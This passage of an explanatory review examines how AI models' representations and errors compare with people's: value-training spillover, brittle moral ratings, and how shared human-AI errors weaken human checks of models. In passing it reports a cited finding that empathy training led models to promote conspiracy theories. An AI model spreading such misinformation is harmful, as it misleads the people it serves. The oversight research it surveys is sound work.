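A harder test is whether training a language model on one value changes its behaviour on others in the way its developers expect. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The researchers trained four open models on 49 of these values, one at a time, using two training methods, and measured each model's choices in 11,188 scenarios that set two values against each other. A score of 0.5 for a second value means that, after training, the model supports that value in half of the cases where it previously did not.

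If similarity governs how training on one value spreads to others, training should spread more between values that are more alike. The evidence for this depended on how similarity was measured. Similarity between written descriptions of the values, measured with a standard text model, correlated with the spread of training at only 0.05. Similarity between a model's activations when it applied the values correlated at 0.45, out of a maximum possible of about 0.89.

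This supports half of the argument, since a model's similarity judgments partly predict where the effects of its training will spread. Liu and colleagues did not ask people which values are alike, so their study does not show whether more human-like similarity judgments would make the spread more human-like. It does show that developers cannot predict the spread from the values' wording. One earlier study they cite found that training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

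A model's moral judgments can also resemble people's on familiar cases but differ from them on slightly altered ones. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 scenarios from earlier psychology studies by altering a few words or even one letter. In one scenario, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". On a scale from −4 to 4, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82.

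The ratings of four language models correlated with those of 374 people at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. People changed their ratings by an average of 2.20 points, and the models by only 0.42 to 1.25. The models' smaller changes are the moral counterpart of excessive invariance in vision, and the near-perfect agreement on the original scenarios did not reveal this problem. One of the four, Centaur, had been fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, yet it did about as well as the model it was built from. All four are old by now, and newer models may respond more to such changes.

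### When agreement means sharing mistakes

People are sometimes wrong, and a model that agrees with them perfectly will be wrong on the same cases. This matters most when a person checks the model's answers. Suppose a person and a model each get 20% of cases wrong. If their errors are unrelated (an error consistency of 0), both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the error rate is e and error consistency is κ, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

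e² + κe(1 − e).

With κ at 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. The table shows how this affects a human check in which the person answers independently and questions the model only when their answers differ.

| Error consistency | Both wrong | Model's errors the check misses | Cases questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 0% |

The check misses three times as many errors at 0.5 as at 0, even though neither the person nor the model is less accurate. It also creates less work at 0.5, since fewer cases need a second look. The calculation assumes only two possible answers. With more, the person and the model could give different wrong answers, and their disagreement would still reveal a problem.

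Research on human–AI complementarity looks for ways to combine people and models so that they do better together than either does alone, which is possible only if they make different mistakes. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that image classifiers agreed with one another more than with people, and that adding a less accurate person to a team helped more than adding a more accurate machine.

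Engineers can also train a model to be accurate where people make errors, rather than to reproduce those errors. *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) describes a case in which over 68% of people's errors fell in a region containing 10% of the examples. Training a model to work with people cut its error rate in that region from 29% to zero, but increased its errors where people were almost perfect.

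*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human and AI errors overlap on 3,957 text-based tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all tasks, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong. These figures imply an error consistency of about 0.39. The groups were wrong on 63% of the tasks that Sonnet got wrong, compared with the 37.5% expected if their errors were unrelated.

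Picking the right answer whenever either of the two gave it would have raised accuracy considerably, to 78.0%, but none of the methods for choosing between their answers reliably picked the right one. Across 260 configurations, even the best method for each configuration was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than relying on the better of the two.

Giving people AI help made their errors more like the model's. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy on tasks that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while their overall accuracy hardly changed. A second kind of help, from Google's Gemini, raised overall accuracy by two percentage points but lowered accuracy on tasks that Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison was not a randomized experiment, and the researchers had picked tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. Even so,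 it shows how people can become a weaker check on a model while appearing to perform as well as before.

Shared errors do more harm when nobody knows how good the model is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who combines their own estimate with a model's. If the person knows exactly how accurate the model is, any new information in its estimate helps. If they know only that its estimates have a covariance of at least δ with the truth, they can be sure of gaining only when

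γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's estimates that is error),

where γ is the largest covariance that the two sets of errors might have. If half of the variance in the person's estimates is error and δ is 0.4, γ must be below 0.2. The more errors the two share, the better the model or the worse the person has to be. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly finds that greater overlap between person and model narrows the range of model abilities at which the pair can beat both.

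Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and GPT-5 models correlated at 0.96 on forecasting questions and 0.22 on predicting the results of social science experiments. The forecasting correlation may be high partly because surprising events make all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. Asking the model to take a contrarian view lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but the latter was the only negative correlation among the 12 combinations of prompt and task.

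### Foreseeable errors, and judgments without an outside standard

One reply is that human-like errors are easier to foresee. Most people know that they misread signs in fog, so they can guess that a human-like model will too, and slow a vehicle down. They would be unlikely to guess that a standard network will classify what looks like noise as an elephant, or that a language model will judge it wrong to give an elder a shave. Similar representations can also make it easier to learn from a machine. In the teaching experiment with 480 people, a teacher that was wrong 40% of the time but whose representations matched closely (0.8) produced about the same results as an error-free teacher with a poor match (0.3).

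This reply works only for errors that people know they make. If a person doesn't notice that a plan is unsafe, knowing that the model thinks like them won't help. Errors can also be foreseeable without being human-like. The 2020 study located most human errors using two measurable features of the examples, and engineers can look for a model's weak spots in the same way. Someone who relies on human review may therefore be better off with a model whose errors are unlike people's but well documented.

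Another reply is that some questions have no right answer apart from human judgment. Sucholutsky and Griffiths accept that human representations may not help with problems such as protein folding, where physical laws settle the answer. Wynn and colleagues argue that learning human values, by contrast, is inherently tied to learning in a human way. If people find one melody sadder than another, or a knife more similar to a fork than to a table, no further fact could show them all to be mistaken. For such judgments, accuracy means agreement with people, so the problem of sharing human errors mostly disappears.

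Values fit this description only in part. A person can condemn an action because they misread what happened, then withdraw the judgment once someone explains. A model that learned to reproduce the first reaction would agree with the person but still be wrong by the person's own standards. People also differ in what they value. Wynn and colleagues' experiment averaged scores from 20 English-speaking internet users in the United States, and a learner that matched those averages exactly could still misjudge what a particular user, or another culture, considers fair.
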